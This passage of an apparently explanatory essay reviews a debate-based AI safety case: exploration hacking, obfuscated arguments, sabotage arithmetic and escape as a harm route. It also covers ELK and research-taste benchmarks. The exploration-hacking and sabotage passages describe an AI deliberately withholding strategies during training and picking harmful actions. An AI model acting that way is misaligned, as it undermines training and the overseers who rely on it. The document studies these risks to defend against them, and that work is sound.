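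The weak point in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy because training would reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have settled, but on the wrong strategy. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. In one, developers freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If Alice's reward doesn't fall significantly, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They admit nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. They also call their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch", and leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

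Guan and Hou later trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The models didn't learn to play it well, and there was no sign that they were hiding anything. This suggests a more basic obstacle, which is that a developer would first have to get the training to work.

The second claim compares debate with an enormous imaginary computation, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and human judges rule on every path. Proofs can show that a protocol gives nearly the same answers as that computation. Someone still has to show that the computation's answers are true and that small errors in it don't change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for this stability to be filled in. They hoped that later protocols might not need it, but in 2026 Li and colleagues proved that fragile arguments still take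 a lot of work to check as long as human judgement is a black box. The system may give no answer to an unstable question, which would make it less useful but not dangerous.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. Trial debates on mathematics can measure how often judges are wrong, but judges may make different mistakes on questions without known answers. Even better judges wouldn't notice a debater using the same word in two senses in different branches of an argument if they saw only one branch at a time. Cross-examination penalizes debaters for doing this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

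To see how the last two claims work together, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.1%. About ten actions will be wrong, and the argument assumes that a skilled saboteur chose all ten. That may be acceptable if ruining a research project takes a hundred bad actions. If one is enough, the argument fails, so it covers only settings where single mistakes do little damage.

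Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they aren't confident that anyone can fill its gaps. But they set out a research program to address them, covering better protocols, tests of debate in practice, exploration hacking, high-stakes uses and the step from honest answers to good actions. The institute is pursuing this program and wants to fund others to do the same. The proofs by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others are part of it.

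*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper, objects to alignment researchers using the term "safety case" for arguments made once a system exists. It contrasts this with safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. The objection applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who begin with the conditions of use and require training to continue during deployment. But they name three ways the agent could do harm (sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape) and work through only the first.

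### What Christiano and Irving did next

Irving's part in the safety case fits the approach he described to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, which was to propose a complete algorithm and then repair it. The TL;DR of the 2025 post lists debate and what seem to be the repairs it still needs: exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which looked for methods that would work even in the worst case. Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021), examines how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check. It considers using AI helpers to improve people's own understanding, which is roughly what debate and amplification offer. According to the report, this could fail because training might discover more efficient ways of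 predicting the world than any science people could follow. The AI would then know things that people would never learn, however much help they got.

That is an argument against relying on amplification in every possible case, but it leaves open whether amplification would usually work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he had long been interested in amplification as a way to overcome the basic limits of RLHF. But every such method has to learn from expensive human feedback, and most researchers at the time doubted that even the simplest version was practical. He worked on RLHF partly so that others could build the improvements later, so on this account the industry adopted the first step of a longer plan.

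### Judging research without an answer key

An automated alignment researcher would need to recognize good research, and its supervisors would need to know whether it could. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a scorable part of this skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline made up of the best human attempt at each task. Sherburn estimates that it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

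The results look different on tasks that don't come with a score. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and whose raters felt strongly confident.

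The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, which isn't very rare when many models take the test. Almost all the models scored within the range that chance could explain.

The human figure overstates how well individual researchers do, since their agreement before discussion was only 53%, barely better than chance. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed the proposals. A commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The benchmark measures agreement with those quick opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could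 score lower for disagreeing with them.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it can't reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people. Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.
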